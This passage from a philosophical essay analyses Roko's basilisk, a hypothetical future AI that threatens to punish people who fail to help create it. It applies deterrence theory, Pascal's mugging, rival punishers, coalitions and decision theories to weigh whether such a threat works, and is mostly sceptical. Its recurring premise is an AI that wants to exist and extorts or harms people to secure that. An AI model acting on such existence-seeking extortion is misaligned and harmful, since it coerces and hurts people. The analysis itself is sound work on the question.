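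As the cut-off falls, a result below it becomes much stronger evidence of shirking. At −2, a shirker is 17 times as likely as a hard worker to fall below it, and at −6 about 770 times. With a low enough cut-off, the employer almost never penalises an innocent worker and gets close to the ideal contract he could write if he could watch her work. This requires a penalty that can grow without limit and evidence that keeps getting stronger as the cut-off falls.

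Kadan and Swinkels (2004), in *Moral Hazard with Bounded Payments*, examined what happens when the employer can't pay less than some minimum. If that minimum hurts the employer at all, the best contract pays exactly the minimum for a range of poor results. The worker then faces a fairly common, moderate penalty instead of a very rare, enormous one. A punisher judging a long-dead target would probably face both limits, because it can inflict only so much punishment and the surviving records of what she did may be poor.

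Dixit, McAdams and Skeath (2023) explain, in a paper on the Cuban missile crisis, why a sensible strategist threatens no more harm than is needed to secure compliance. A threat that works never has to be carried out, but its size still matters to the punisher because the threat may fail, or the harm may happen by accident, and the punisher then bears its share of the damage.

### What deters people in practice

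The criminologist Daniel Nagin reviewed the evidence in 2013 and concluded that the certainty of being caught deters people much more effectively than the severity of the punishment, and that making long prison sentences even longer adds little. Tyler (2024), in *Perceptual Deterrence*, likewise finds that the most important factor is how certain people *think* punishment is. He adds that deterrence works but is an expensive way to get small gains in compliance. A target who has never seen the punisher can rely only on her beliefs about how certain punishment is.

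This evidence comes from ordinary rule-breaking, where people know that the police exist and may know someone who has been arrested. We can't infer from it how people respond to a 1 in 10,000 risk from an agent nobody has met. It also describes what people do, which may differ from what they would do if they weighed everything carefully.

One likely reason longer sentences deter so little is that the extra years come last, and people care less about distant losses. A punishment after the target's death would come even later. If she discounts future harm by 3 per cent a year, a punishment of 10,000 units fifty years from now counts as about 2,280 units today, so her critical risk rises from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 2,280.

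A punisher might also misjudge what its targets value. Carlson and Dacey (2008), in *The Sensitivity of Critical Risk Values to Small Changes*, studied deterrence games using prospect theory, in which people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point. They found that very small changes in the assumed values can reverse a challenger's decision about whether to threaten. If real targets are this sensitive, a punisher would need to know them well to choose the right threat.

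### From a finite threat to Pascal's mugging

The critical risk shrinks towards zero as the punishment grows. If the net risk is 1 in a billion, a punishment of 10,000 units gives the target an expected loss of 0.00001 units, which she can ignore. But a punishment of 2 billion units gives her an expected loss of 2 units, so she should give up 1 unit to avoid it. Threatening a larger punishment takes no effort, so it seems that anybody could make a target who reasons this way comply by threatening a large enough one.

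Yudkowsky called this problem *Pascal's mugging* in 2007. In his version, a stranger demands five dollars and threatens to use magic powers to kill an unimaginably large but finite number of people. Nick Bostrom's dialogue *Pascal's Mugging* (2009) replaces the threat with an offer. A mugger who has forgotten his weapon asks Pascal for his wallet and promises to return the next day with many times its value. Pascal doubts him, so the mugger keeps raising the reward until even a tiny chance of getting it is worth more than the wallet. Pascal maximises expected utility, so he hands the wallet over. Unlike Pascal's wager, the deal involves no infinite quantities.

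Giving in to a threat of finite harm can therefore be ordinary or strange, depending on how likely and how large the harm is. Paying 1 to avoid a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing 10,000 is like buying insurance, on better terms than most insurance offers. The same decision looks much odder when the chance is 1 in a quadrillion and someone has increased the harm in proportion.

Such tiny probabilities also come up outside stories about magic. In "Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again" (2021), the philosopher Dylan Balfour describes a mugger who tries to persuade Pascal's descendant with research on existential risk and the long-term future of humanity. Since the future could contain an enormous number of people, an everyday act with a minuscule chance of affecting humanity's survival can have a huge expected value. A threat from a future AI lies somewhere between the magical mugging and Balfour's, because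 the AI might well be possible even if its policy of punishing people is far-fetched.

Some philosophers reply that utility is bounded, meaning that there is a limit to how bad any outcome can be. If the limit is a million units and complying is a harm of 1 unit, the target can ignore any net risk below 1 in a million, whatever the punisher claims. But a bound also makes her nearly indifferent to differences between very large harms. Suppose a harm of *h* units counts as a million × *h* / (a million + *h*), which approaches the limit gradually. She would then prefer a 99 per cent chance of a harm of 10 billion to a certain harm of 100 million. Most people would find that choice hard to defend, because it accepts a harm a hundred times as large in exchange for a 1 per cent chance of escaping harm.

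Another reply is to treat sufficiently small probabilities as zero. People often do this, and it lets them dismiss the mugger's threat. But small risks add up, so someone who ignores every risk below 1 in a million will do nothing about a risk of 1 in 2 million, even if she runs it a million times and so has a 39 per cent chance of suffering the harm at least once. She could avoid this by judging all the risks together, but then she has to decide which risks belong together, and different groupings will give different answers.

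The target could also assign lower credence to claims of greater harm. The economist Robin Hanson suggested a reason to do so when the harm would fall on many people, namely that very few people can be in a position to decide the fate of many others. If the target's credence in a claimed harm of *H* never exceeds 1 / (2 × *H*), her expected loss never exceeds half a unit, so she never gives up 1 unit to avoid it.

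A little evidence can upset this balance. If the claimed harm is 10²⁰, her credence starts at no more than 5 in 10²¹. If she then sees something a million times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false, her credence rises to 5 in 10¹⁵. She still thinks the claim is absurd, but her expected loss is now 500,000, so she ought to pay. She could make her credence fall more steeply with the size of the harm, but then she might be unable to accept a true claim about a very large harm on any evidence she could realistically get. Balfour's case is awkward for her too, because she would have to be extremely sceptical about ordinary estimates of how many people might live in the future.

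None of the replies helps a target who really does face a net risk of 1 in 1,000, since that isn't a tiny probability and 10,000 isn't an astronomical harm. Anyone who wants to show that the finite threat works without turning it into a mugging therefore has to argue that the net risk is reasonably large. (Punishers with opposite demands could bring it down, even to below zero.)

### When the punisher harms a copy

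So far *H* has been a loss to the target herself, but if the punisher can harm only a simulated copy of her, *H* depends on how much she cares about the copy. If she cares a hundredth as much about it as about herself, a punishment of 10,000 units to the copy counts as a loss of 100 units to her, and her critical risk rises from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100.

How much she should care depends partly on what makes someone the same person over time. On a biological view, she is a living organism and dies when it does, so the copy is somebody else. On a psychological view, she survives as whoever inherits her memories and character in the right way, and some philosophers think an accurate simulation could inherit them that way. But the punisher could run two simulations at once. They would be two people, so they couldn't both be her, and neither seems to have a better claim to be her than the other.

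Derek Parfit argued in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that psychological connection, rather than identity, is what matters in such cases. A target could have this connection to both copies, and Parfit thought it comes in degrees. If he was right, she has some reason to care about an accurate copy in the way she cares about her own future, and less reason to care about a rough approximation put together from old records.

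She might also care about the copy simply because it is a person who would suffer, in which case the threat would resemble one to harm a hostage. But she would then also have to consider everyone else the punisher would harm if it came to exist, and complying makes its existence more likely.

Suppose she cares equally about everyone, the net risk to her copy is 1 in 1,000, and her help would add one in 100 billion to the probability that the punisher exists. Complying costs her 1 unit and spares her copy an expected loss of 10, for a net gain of 9. If the punisher would impose the same 10,000 units on more than 90 million other people, her help would add more than 9 units of expected harm to them, so she should defy the threat.

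If the target cares only weakly about her copies, a punisher could try to compensate by running more of them. A thousand copies, each of which matters to her a thousandth as much as she does, would together matter as much as she does if the harms add up. It isn't clear that they do when the copies are identical and have exactly the same experiences. And if the punisher can make unlimited copies, he can always threaten a larger number, like Pascal's mugger.

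### When the target may already be the copy

A forum post, *(Why) Does the Basilisk Argument fail?*, tries to avoid the question of why anyone should care about a copy. It assumes that the right computation is enough to produce conscious experience, so anybody's experiences could in principle be part of a simulation. The author imagines a person deciding whether to do everything she can to create simulated observers who will face the same choice and suffer if they refuse. If she refuses, she may be one of those observers, created by somebody who agreed. The threat can therefore matter to her even if she doesn't care about copies, because she might be the one punished.

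The post uses Bostrom's *self-sampling assumption* to argue that she probably *is* simulated. This is the rule that one should reason as if one were a random member of some group of observers. On the ordinary hypothesis, the observers are about 7 billion humans, and perhaps one in 10,000 has ever considered the question. On the rival hypothesis, people who answered yes have filled the universe with simulated observers, nearly all of whom are considering it. A random observer is about 10,000 times more likely to be considering the question on the rival hypothesis, so finding oneself considering it favours that hypothesis by the same factor.

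That factor multiplies the starting odds, which the post doesn't give. If the simulation hypothesis began at 1 in a trillion, it ends up at 1 in 100 million, far below a critical risk of 1 in 10,000. If it began at 1 in 10 million, it ends up at about 1 in 1,000, and the target should comply if doing so means a loss of only 1. A low starting figure seems reasonable because the hypothesis requires that simulated minds be conscious, that somebody gain the power to make vast numbers of them, and that they use this power to punish people for answering one particular question.

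The factor of 10,000 also depends on which group of observers one chooses. If the group includes only observers who are thinking about the question, the probability is 1 on both hypotheses and the evidence favours neither. The author also suggests that having the experiences he identifies as his own may not be evidence for either hypothesis, because exactly one observer has them on both.

Other rules would make simulation *more* likely. The *self-indication assumption* favours hypotheses in proportion to how many observers they place in one's own situation. If 700,000 humans have considered the question, and under the simulation hypothesis 700 trillion simulated people do so, the rule favours that hypothesis by a factor of a billion. Bostrom objects that this rule would let someone become almost certain that the universe is enormous without looking at it. Philosophers have not settled which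 rule is right.

Whether complying helps a person who thinks she may be simulated depends on what the simulators punish. If they punish her for what the person she was copied from did, nothing she does now can change that. If they punish her for her own answer, she can protect herself by saying yes, but she can't help create anything outside the simulation. The simulators would then be using a universe's worth of resources on people who can do nothing for them.

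An agent might punish others because it fears that someone is simulating it and will punish it if it doesn't. One commenter on the post considers a chain of such agents, each punishing because it expects a later one to punish it otherwise. The chain must end by the time the universe runs out of usable energy. The last agent has nobody to fear and so no reason to punish. The agent before it therefore has nothing to fear either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier agent.

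The demand is also very large. The same commenter objects that a rational agent asks how much to take away from its other goals, never whether to do everything it can for something. If the target would lose 5,000 units by doing everything she can, a punishment of 10,000 units gives her a critical risk of 1 in 2. The factor of 10,000 raises her risk from 1 in 10 million to only 1 in 1,000, and the risk would have to be 500 times higher still before complying was worth it.

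## Rival threats with opposite demands

Most of the calculations so far assume that a target who complies is safe. But the net risk is *d* − *a*, where *a* is the chance that somebody punishes her for complying. If another punisher wants the opposite, *a* could be as large as *d*, and complying would make her no safer.

Pascal's wager faces a version of this problem. Pascal argued that believing in God is the best bet, because any chance of an infinite reward outweighs any finite loss. Denis Diderot replied that "An Imam could reason just as well this way", as Alan Hájek recounts in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pascal's Wager*. The same reasoning supports following every god who saves only his own followers, and nobody can follow them all. Philosophers call this the *many-gods objection*. Rival gods are easy to invent. James Cargile proposed one for every real number, each of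 whom prefers contemplating that number to doing anything else. Hájek's *Notes to Pascal's Wager* mentions Michael Martin's "perverse master", who punishes people for wagering on him and rewards those who don't.

### From infinite stakes to finite ones

If the rewards are infinite, betting on a god who favours sceptics has the same infinite expected value as betting on Pascal's God, provided the sceptics' god has even a tiny probability of existing. Craig Duncan (2018), in *The Many Gods Objection to Pascal's Wager*, thinks this doesn't make the two bets equally good. He imagines two lottery tickets and an urn of a million marbles, one of them white. One ticket wins unless the white marble is drawn, and the other wins only if it is. With an infinite prize, both tickets have infinite expected value, yet anyone would take the one that is almost certain to win.

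Duncan therefore gives salvation a value *H* that is finite but as large as one likes, so that probabilities matter again. Becoming a Christian then pays only if

*p*(Christian-favouring god) − *p*(sceptic-favouring god) > *f* / *H*

where *f* is what the believer stands to lose in this life. This has the same form as the target's problem, with a net risk on the left and a critical risk on the right.

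Duncan's *H* is so large that the right side is practically zero, so the slightest difference on the left would settle the matter. He argues that nobody can tell which way the difference goes. Scripture gives weak evidence for a god who favours Christians. But a god who provided too little evidence and rewarded people for respecting that lack would be less unjust than one who rewarded them for ignoring it. Duncan puts both probabilities at no more than a small fraction of 1 per cent, and doubts that anyone can estimate them precisely enough to rank them.

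When punishments are finite, a rival threat matters even if it is smaller than the original. A punisher who threatens half as much harm counts for half as much, whereas a god who offers a finite reward loses to one who offers an infinite reward.

Suppose that punisher A exists with probability 0.1 and punishes 1 in 100 of the people who refuse to help it. Punisher B exists with probability 0.05 and punishes 1 in 50 of the people who help A. Both threaten 10,000 units of harm. The target faces a 1 in 1,000 chance of punishment if she refuses (0.1 × 0.01) and the same chance if she helps (0.05 × 0.02), so helping A does not reduce her risk. If the help itself harms her by 1 unit, she is 1 unit worse off on average by helping. If B threatened 20,000 units, she would be 11 units worse off.

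B doesn't have to cancel A's threat exactly. If it punished only 1 in 55 of A's helpers, the net risk would be 1 in 11,000. That is still below the critical risk of 1 in 10,000, so she should still refuse. How much of A's threat the rivals have to cancel depends on what A demands:

| Cost of complying with A | Critical risk | Share of A's threat that rivals must cancel |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 units | 1 in 100,000 | 99 per cent |
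| 1 unit | 1 in 10,000 | 90 per cent |
| 5 units | 1 in 2,000 | 50 per cent |
| 10 units | 1 in 1,000 | None |

### Why a rival would punish A's helpers

B can have the same motive as A, so it need not be an arbitrary invention to make the calculation work. If both want to exist and only one can, anything that makes A more likely makes B less likely, so B gains by deterring people from helping A.

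Rivals still have an incentive to punish A's helpers even if there are many rivals. In the running example, A exists in 0.1 of worlds, full compliance would add one in 100,000 to that share, and punishing uses up a billionth of a world. Suppose 1,000 equally likely rivals occupy the other 0.9 of worlds, and A's extra share comes equally from all of them. Each rival would then lose one in 100 million from its share of worlds. If it could prevent this loss by punishing A's helpers, it would gain about 11,000 times what it gave up. So anyone who thinks A would punish because punishing uses so few resources should expect A's rivals to punish for the same reason.

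### Dividing the probability

Critics of the basilisk argument also point out that a target can imagine an enormous number of punishers, and that if only one can exist, her probabilities for them must sum to at most 1.

Suppose there are ten possible punishers, each with a 0.01 chance of existing, and each would punish 1 in 100 of the people who didn't help it. A target who helps nobody faces a total risk of 1 in 1,000. If she can help only one punisher, she removes a tenth of that risk, or 1 in 10,000, so she is indifferent if helping means a loss of 1 unit and punishment a loss of 10,000. With 100 punishers sharing the same total probability, she would remove only 1 in 100,000. If each of the ten punished more than 1 in 90 of its rivals' helpers, but still 1 in 100 of the people who helped nobody, helping any of them would raise her total risk.

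Some critics suppose that there are 10¹⁰⁰ possible punishers, all equally likely. Any one of them would then have to threaten a loss of more than 10¹⁰⁰ units to justify giving up 1 unit, and the argument would become Pascal's mugging.

The possible punishers don't have to be equally likely. The target has some evidence about what an AI that people on this planet might build in the next few decades would be like, and such an AI isn't a random draw from all the minds anyone could describe. The number of different demands also matters more than the number of punishers. If a hundred punishers want the same thing, a single act could satisfy them all, and the target can add their probabilities together.

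### Not knowing what the punisher wants

Even if only one punisher is possible, the target may not know what it wants her to do. Research she pays for might even help people find a way to prevent it.

Suppose she is considering an act that would leave her 1 unit worse off. The punisher either wants her to do it or wants her not to, and if she chooses wrongly she runs a 1 in 1,000 risk of punishment. If *q* is the probability that the punisher wants the act, doing it lowers her risk of punishment by (2*q* − 1) / 1,000. This reduction is zero at *q* = 0.5 and reaches the critical 1 in 10,000 at *q* = 0.55, so she needs to be right only slightly more often than a coin toss for the act to be worthwhile.

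That is a low bar if she has any real insight into the punisher, but it is much higher if the threat is weaker. If the risk from getting it wrong is 1 in 8,000, she has to be 90 per cent sure what the punisher wants, and if it is 1 in 10,000, she has to be certain just to break even. The calculation also leaves out the possibility that the punisher doesn't care about the act, which would reduce the net risk further.

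### Rivals that offer rewards

A punisher may also have to compete with an agent that offers a reward. Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that A exists and would carry out its threat against the target, and the same chance that a rewarder exists and would keep its promise to her. She can help only one of them. Helping A spares her an expected loss of 10 units. If the rewarder promises 20,000 units, helping it brings an expected gain of 20 units, so she should help the rewarder, even though A might punish her.

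Rivals could also compete by demanding less. If two agents offer the same reward and one asks for a tenth as much effort, the target should choose the one that asks for less. Some critics of the basilisk argument conclude that this competition would end with an agent that asks for almost nothing and threatens nobody.

One problem with this conclusion is that an agent that asks for very little also gets very little help. A billion people giving one cent each would provide $10 million, while a thousand people giving $1 million each would provide $1 billion. The more demanding agent could therefore be more likely to exist, even with far fewer supporters.

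The other problem is that an agent can threaten and reward at the same time. In the example, an agent that did both would give a selfish target 30 units of reason to help it, while the rewarder would give 20. A target who cared about the other people the threatening agent might harm could still prefer the rewarder, but competition alone doesn't eliminate threats.

Rewards may also require more resources than threats, because an agent never has to carry out a successful threat, while a successful offer obliges it to reward everyone who accepted. This would hardly matter to an agent with the power of a star. But the target has no better way to check the promise than the threat, and once the agent exists, it has no more obvious reason to reward its helpers than to punish its opponents.

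### Is A more likely than its rivals?

The strongest reply to all these rivals is that being able to imagine a punisher doesn't make it as likely as A. If B's probability were 0.0005 instead of 0.05, B would reduce the target's net risk by only 1 per cent, and she would still face nearly ten times the critical risk. Defenders of Pascal reply to the many-gods objection in the same way. Jeff Jordan dismisses some of the stranger gods because no tradition supports them, and William Lycan and George Schlesinger argue that an absolutely perfect God is a simpler hypothesis than a god with arbitrary preferences. Paul Saka responds to people who limit the wager to the options Pascal's contemporaries took seriously by arguing that those contemporaries knew of several religions and could easily have thought of more.

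A's wish to exist also seems easier to predict than the opposite wish. Anyone who knows the rules of chess can predict that a strong program will usually give up a pawn rather than a queen, even though they can't foresee its every move. Similarly, someone who knows very little about a future AI might still expect it to want to exist. An AI that punished people for creating it would need a much odder goal.

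This is a good reply to Martin's perverse master. It doesn't work against B, because B also wants to exist and punishes A's helpers for that reason. The simple assumption that AIs want to exist predicts both threats.

If the possible AIs differ a lot, A has more to gain by replacing the others, but they also have more to lose. A defender of the argument could say that the possible AIs are so alike that A has hardly any rivals. In that case, A would gain little by replacing the others and would have little reason to threaten anyone.

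The exception is a world where the alternative to A is no powerful AI at all. If A's extra share comes entirely from such worlds, no rival AI loses by it, and there may be nobody to punish A's helpers. Rivals therefore matter most if some powerful AI is coming anyway and people can influence which one.

### The famous version

Another reply appeals to what Schelling called a *focal point*, an option that people choose when they have to coordinate without communicating, because it stands out. Two people who have to meet in New York but haven't agreed where might both go to the main railway station. Many more people have heard of Roko's basilisk than of any AI that punishes the basilisk's helpers, so A might expect more people to respond to its threat.

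Fame affects how many people respond to a threat, but it is weak evidence of which AI will exist. If B had only a thousandth of A's audience, it would also gain only a thousandth as much from its threat. Each of the 1,000 rivals in the earlier example would still gain about 11 times what it gave up. B's threat is also aimed at people who are thinking about helping A, so A's fame brings the threat to more of them.

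The famous version of the threat has no settled demand. Roko's benevolent AI wanted people to fund work on existential risk, but the selfish version could lose out if that work led to a benevolent AI. Donating to AI safety might therefore anger the selfish AI even if it satisfied the benevolent one.

Support for A might snowball if each helper made A more likely and so gave others more reason to help. Hájek describes a model by Paul Bartha in which a person's probabilities for various gods shift in successive rounds towards those that looked most worth choosing. Bartha finds stable outcomes that partly vindicate Pascal. But the effect is far too small in the running example, where even full compliance would raise A's probability only from 0.1 to 0.10001 and the risk of refusing only from 0.001 to 0.0010001.

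### A coalition of punishers

The rivals might form a coalition. Agents that can make acausal threats might also be able to make acausal agreements, and policy-based decision theories are partly attempts to solve such coordination problems. If A and B both agreed to punish anyone who helped neither of them, their threats would add up instead of cancelling. In the original example, the net risk would rise from zero to 1 in 500, which is twenty times the critical risk.

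Even a fairly unlikely coalition could justify complying. If there is a 1 in 10 chance that A and B cooperate, and their threats cancel otherwise, the net risk is 1 in 5,000. That is twice the critical risk when complying means losing 1 unit. The target should refuse only if the chance of a coalition is below 1 in 20.

A coalition works only if its members benefit from one another's existence. For example, ten AIs with different goals could agree that whichever one came to exist would devote a tenth of its world to each member's goals. None of them would then care which member came to exist, and they would all want people to help create a member rather than an outsider.

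The target would still have to know who belonged to the coalition and what would help it. AIs that cared about people would have reasons to oppose it and might form a rival coalition. The target would then face the original example again, with two groups in place of A and B. Agents good enough at bargaining to share out whole worlds might also agree not to extort anyone. None of this rules out a coalition, but defenders of the threat need to show both that one is reasonably likely and that its demand is clear.

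### A small net risk and an unknown one

A target might refuse to help A because she thinks the net risk is too small, or because she can't tell whether it is positive or negative. Either reason can justify doing nothing.

If she thinks the net risk is 1 in 20,000, helping A costs her 1 unit and saves her half a unit on average. Refusing is better by her own estimate, even though A's threat is stronger than its rivals'. But if every punisher threatened 30,000 units instead of 10,000, helping would save her 1.5 units on average, so she should help.

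Suppose instead that she knows only that *d* and *a* are each between zero and 1 in 500. Helping A might spare her up to 20 units of harm or expose her to up to 20 more, in addition to the 1 unit she loses by helping. Making all the punishments worse wouldn't strengthen the case for helping A, because it would increase the possible harm on both sides. This is how Duncan can reject Pascal's wager even though he allows *H* to be as large as anyone likes.

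If she can't tell which risk is greater, she has no reason to help, but that alone doesn't show that refusing is better. She also needs a rule for making decisions when she can't settle on a probability. If she treats the two risks as equal on average, they cancel, so she refuses and keeps her 1 unit. If she prefers to avoid the worst case, she still refuses, because she could lose 21 units by helping and 20 by refusing. But if she were sure that *a* was no more than 1 in 1,000, she could lose at most 11 units by helping, so under the same rule she would comply.

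## Why the punisher would carry it out afterwards

The net risk depends on *d*, the probability that the punisher would punish a target who defied it. A common objection to Roko's argument is that *d* must be close to zero. By the time the punisher can act, the target has already chosen, so punishing her would use resources without changing her choice.

Suppose that once the target has chosen, the punisher values its world at *U*, and punishing reduces that value by *c*. The punisher gets *U* − *c* if it punishes and *U* if it doesn't, so a causal reasoner never punishes if *c* is above zero. Before the target chose, a small *c* made the condition *g* × *V* > *p* × *c* easier to meet, because a gain could outweigh the loss. Afterwards there is no gain to outweigh it, so reducing *c* from 5 units to a billionth of a unit doesn't change the decision.

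*Worrying less about acausal extortion*, a forum post for people frightened by the argument, quotes a 2014 statement in which Yudkowsky makes this objection. He adds that causal decision theory treats the problem this way, and that other theories treat it differently.

Even a causal reasoner might punish if something had bound it in advance, if it had a reputation to protect, or if it enjoyed punishing. Other agents might punish because they stick to a policy that looked best beforehand. It is less clear that any of these reasons could apply to a punisher that acts only once, after all its targets have chosen.

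### Binding the punisher in advance

Schelling's devices work by changing the punisher's last move. An army that burns the bridge behind it can't retreat, so its enemy has no reason to hope it will. The equivalent in the two-move game is to remove the punisher's option of doing nothing. An automatic mechanism does this if nobody can switch it off. The strategist Herman Kahn described an extreme version in 1960, a "doomsday machine" that would destroy all human life if it detected a nuclear attack. Delegation keeps the option of doing nothing but gives the decision to someone who would rather punish.

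Each device has to be in place before the target chooses whether to comply. A punisher that built an automatic mechanism after the target had refused to comply would spend resources on both the mechanism and the punishment, and gain nothing from either.

The punisher can also renegotiate some commitments after the target defies the threat. Suppose the punisher has promised to pay a bank 8 units for failing to punish. Once the target has defied the threat, the punisher would lose 5 units by punishing, and the bank would get nothing. Both would do better if the bank accepted 3 units to cancel the promise. A target who expects this deal will defy the threat, so the promise works only if the bank can't or won't renegotiate.

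The punisher in Roko's argument can't use these devices itself, because it doesn't exist when the targets choose. Its backers could use them on its behalf. For example, a company could build an AI with an instruction to punish everyone who had refused to invest. But the company would then be making an ordinary threat, which investors could investigate or report to the police. It would also have to keep the instruction after the money had come in, when it no longer gained anything from it. The AI might remove the instruction itself if it could, since following it would use up resources.

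### Protecting a reputation

A punisher may accept a loss now if it expects later targets to notice. The economist Reinhard Selten showed in 1978 that this common-sense idea is hard to justify. In his example, a chain store has branches in 20 towns and faces one possible competitor in each, one town at a time. If the competitor stays out, the chain earns 5 in that town. If the competitor opens a shop, the chain can share the market, which gives each 2, or start a price war, which gives each nothing.

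In the last town, the chain has no later competitors to scare off, so it will share the market there. Everyone can work this out, so a price war in the 19th town can't influence what happens in the 20th, and the chain will share the market in the 19th as well. The same reasoning applies all the way back to the first town. The chain earns 40 in total, when it would have earned 100 if every competitor had stayed out. Selten accepted the logic but said that in the chain's place he would still follow the seemingly obvious strategy of fighting the first few competitors to scare off the rest, and that he would be surprised if it didn't work. He called this conflict the *chain-store paradox*.

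David Kreps and Robert Wilson offered a solution in 1982, as did Paul Milgrom and John Roberts in a separate paper. Both papers dropped the assumption that everyone is certain what the chain wants. The chain might be a *committed type*, which fights every time however much money it loses. If there is even a small chance of this, an ordinary chain has a reason to imitate a committed one, because sharing the market even once would reveal that it is ordinary.

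We can apply Kreps and Wilson's solution to the two-move game. Suppose the punisher faces 20 targets in turn, and each sees what happened to the earlier ones. A target loses 10 by complying and 100 if punished, so her critical risk is 1 in 10. At the start, there is a 1 in 500 chance that the punisher is a committed type. If nobody has defied it yet, the next target faces these risks:

| Targets left, including this one | Chance of punishment if she defies |
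|---|---|
| 4 or more | Certain |
| 3 | 1 in 5 |
| 2 | 1 in 50 |
| 1 | 1 in 500 |

The first 18 targets comply, even though the punisher is almost certainly an ordinary one that dislikes punishing. With two targets left, an ordinary punisher would punish only occasionally. If it always punished, the last target would learn nothing from seeing a punishment and would defy the punisher anyway.

The bottom row shows the case of a single target. No later target is watching, so an ordinary punisher has no reputation to protect, and the target faces only the original 1 in 500 chance that the punisher is a committed type. Having millions of targets would not help the punisher in Roko's argument, because they all choose before it has punished anyone and so cannot learn from what happened to the others.

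Later work confirms how much reputation depends on a visible record. *Reputation for Playing Mixed Actions* (Pei 2021) describes a standard result by Drew Fudenberg and David Levine about a patient player who meets an endless series of short-lived opponents. If the opponents can see what he has done before, and there is some chance that he is a committed type, he can do at least as well in the long run as if he were committed. He may do badly at first, but only for a limited number of rounds.

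Pei shows that this guarantee can fail if the committed type acts partly at random and the opponents are also unsure about something else that affects their best response. In one example, a firm tries to build a reputation for good service. The firm can guarantee itself a payoff of 1 if the committed type always exerts high effort. But if that type occasionally exerts less, however rarely, there is an equilibrium in which the firm gets only a half, because its customers can't tell from its record which product to buy. A punisher that punished only in a few randomly chosen worlds might have a similar problem if its targets didn't know what it wanted, even if they could see its record.

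Once it exists, the punisher might still want a reputation among the people or AIs around it. It could punish people who had defied it in the past to frighten those it was dealing with now. But then it would choose the victims who made the best example, and people who had failed to help create it might be a poor choice, because nobody alive at that point could commit the same offence.

### A taste for revenge

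A punisher that enjoys punishing doesn't need a reputation. The economist Robert Frank argued in *Passions Within Reason* (1988) that emotions such as anger can be useful for this reason. Suppose someone steals a $200 briefcase, and taking the thief to court would cost its owner $300 in lost earnings. A purely calculating owner wouldn't go to court, so a thief who knew this could safely take the briefcase. If the thief knew the owner would go to court out of anger, the thief would probably leave it alone.

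A taste for revenge will lead the punisher to punish only if revenge is worth more to it than the resources punishing uses, which are 5 units in the two-move game. If punishing uses only a billionth of the punisher's resources, even a very faint wish for revenge is enough. The objection that punishing is wasteful is therefore less decisive than it looks, because it assumes that the punisher is indifferent to punishing itself.

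An equally slight dislike of hurting people would stop the punisher from carrying out the threat. If punishing takes almost no effort or resources, whether the punisher does it depends on minor preferences that nobody can predict.

Humans may want revenge because their ancestors lived in small groups, where a reputation for retaliating was useful. An AI might pick up this desire from human writing, or its designers might put it there. But wanting to exist in more worlds isn't a reason to resent anyone. Resenting people for not helping to create it would be odd even by human standards, since hardly anyone resents strangers for not introducing their parents to each other. An AI with arbitrary resentments might just as easily resent the people who did create it.

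### Intending to punish

Someone without a taste for revenge could still try to decide beforehand to punish. "Some Paradoxes of Deterrence" (1978), by the philosopher Gregory Kavka, examines whether this is possible. Kavka considered a government that could very probably prevent a terrible attack by sincerely intending to retaliate, although retaliating would kill many innocent people and do no good. He thought it could be right to form this intention even though it would be wrong to act on it. But a rational and morally good government would know it would have conclusive reasons not to retaliate, so it couldn't sincerely intend to. To form the intention, it might first have to make itself less rational or less moral, and Kavka argued that doing so could be right.

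In 1983 Kavka made the same point with an example that didn't involve bombs. A billionaire offers someone $1 million for intending, at midnight, to drink a toxin the next afternoon. The toxin would make her ill for a day but do no lasting harm. If she has the intention at midnight, she will be paid before the afternoon, whether or not she then drinks the toxin. By the afternoon, she will have no reason to drink it. Kavka thought that because she knows this at midnight, she couldn't intend to drink it, and so wouldn't get the money.

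A threat has the same structure, with punishing in place of drinking the toxin.

David Gauthier argued against Kavka in "Deterrence, Maximization, and Rationality" (1984) that if it is rational to adopt an intention to retaliate, it is also rational to act on it, even after deterrence has failed. On this view, one should judge the plan as a whole and then carry it out. In the two-move game, the plan gains 50 if the target complies and loses 5 if she defies, so it is worth adopting as long as the chance that she defies is below 10 in 11. If she does defy, that is bad luck and doesn't show the punisher that the plan was a bad one.

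Derek Parfit thought this confuses the reasons for having a disposition with the reasons for acting on it. In *Reasons and Persons*, he uses an example in which a robber threatens a man's family to make him open a safe. The man takes a drug that makes him temporarily irrational, and the robber sees that threats no longer have any effect on him. It was rational to take the drug, but what the man does under its influence is still irrational. Parfit would likewise say that it could be rational for a punisher to make itself disposed to punish, while the punishing remained irrational.

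Gauthier later moved closer to his critics' view. In "Assure and Threaten" (1994), he proposed that people should carry out a plan only if doing so leaves them better off than if they had never adopted it. Someone who drinks the toxin passes this test, because a day's illness and $1 million are better than neither. A punisher whose threat has failed doesn't pass, because it would lose 5 units by punishing and would have lost nothing by never making the threat.

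A punisher could try to meet the new test by counting all its threats together. If 18 of its 20 targets comply and it punishes the other two, it gains 890 units overall. But a punisher that acts once, in one world, has no successes of its own to offset the failure. It would have to count gains in other worlds, and it would need a reason to think its own decision was connected to them.

Gauthier and Parfit disagree about what counts as "rational", but an agent with a fixed disposition to punish will punish on either view. Both, however, discuss agents that adopt an intention or disposition before the other side acts. The punisher in Roko's argument could not do so, and would have to act on a policy it would have adopted if it had been able to.

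### Can a causal reasoner change its mind?

Policy-based decision theories do tell agents to act on such policies. An AI that began as a causal reasoner might see the advantages of these theories and rewrite itself to follow one. In *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, Soares and Fallenstein (2015) worked out what kind of agent it would turn itself into.

In one thought experiment, a causal reasoner is about to play a prisoner's dilemma against a copy of itself. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If the reasoner can rewrite itself before the copying, it makes itself cooperate, because the copy will then cooperate too. If it can rewrite itself only after the copying, it leaves itself unchanged, because the copy is by then a separate agent that the rewrite would not affect. The reasoner's goals are the same in both cases, but what it can cause is different.

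A causal reasoner would therefore rewrite itself into an agent that takes account of predictions only if they depend causally on the rewriting. This agent is nicknamed *Son of CDT*, where CDT stands for causal decision theory. *Son of CDT*, an article in the online encyclopedia Arbital, explains how the agent would handle Newcomb's problem. The agent takes one box if the predictor examines it after the rewriting, but takes both if the predictor examined the *old* agent and worked out what it would become. Any further agents it creates will use the same cutoff, the moment of the original rewriting.

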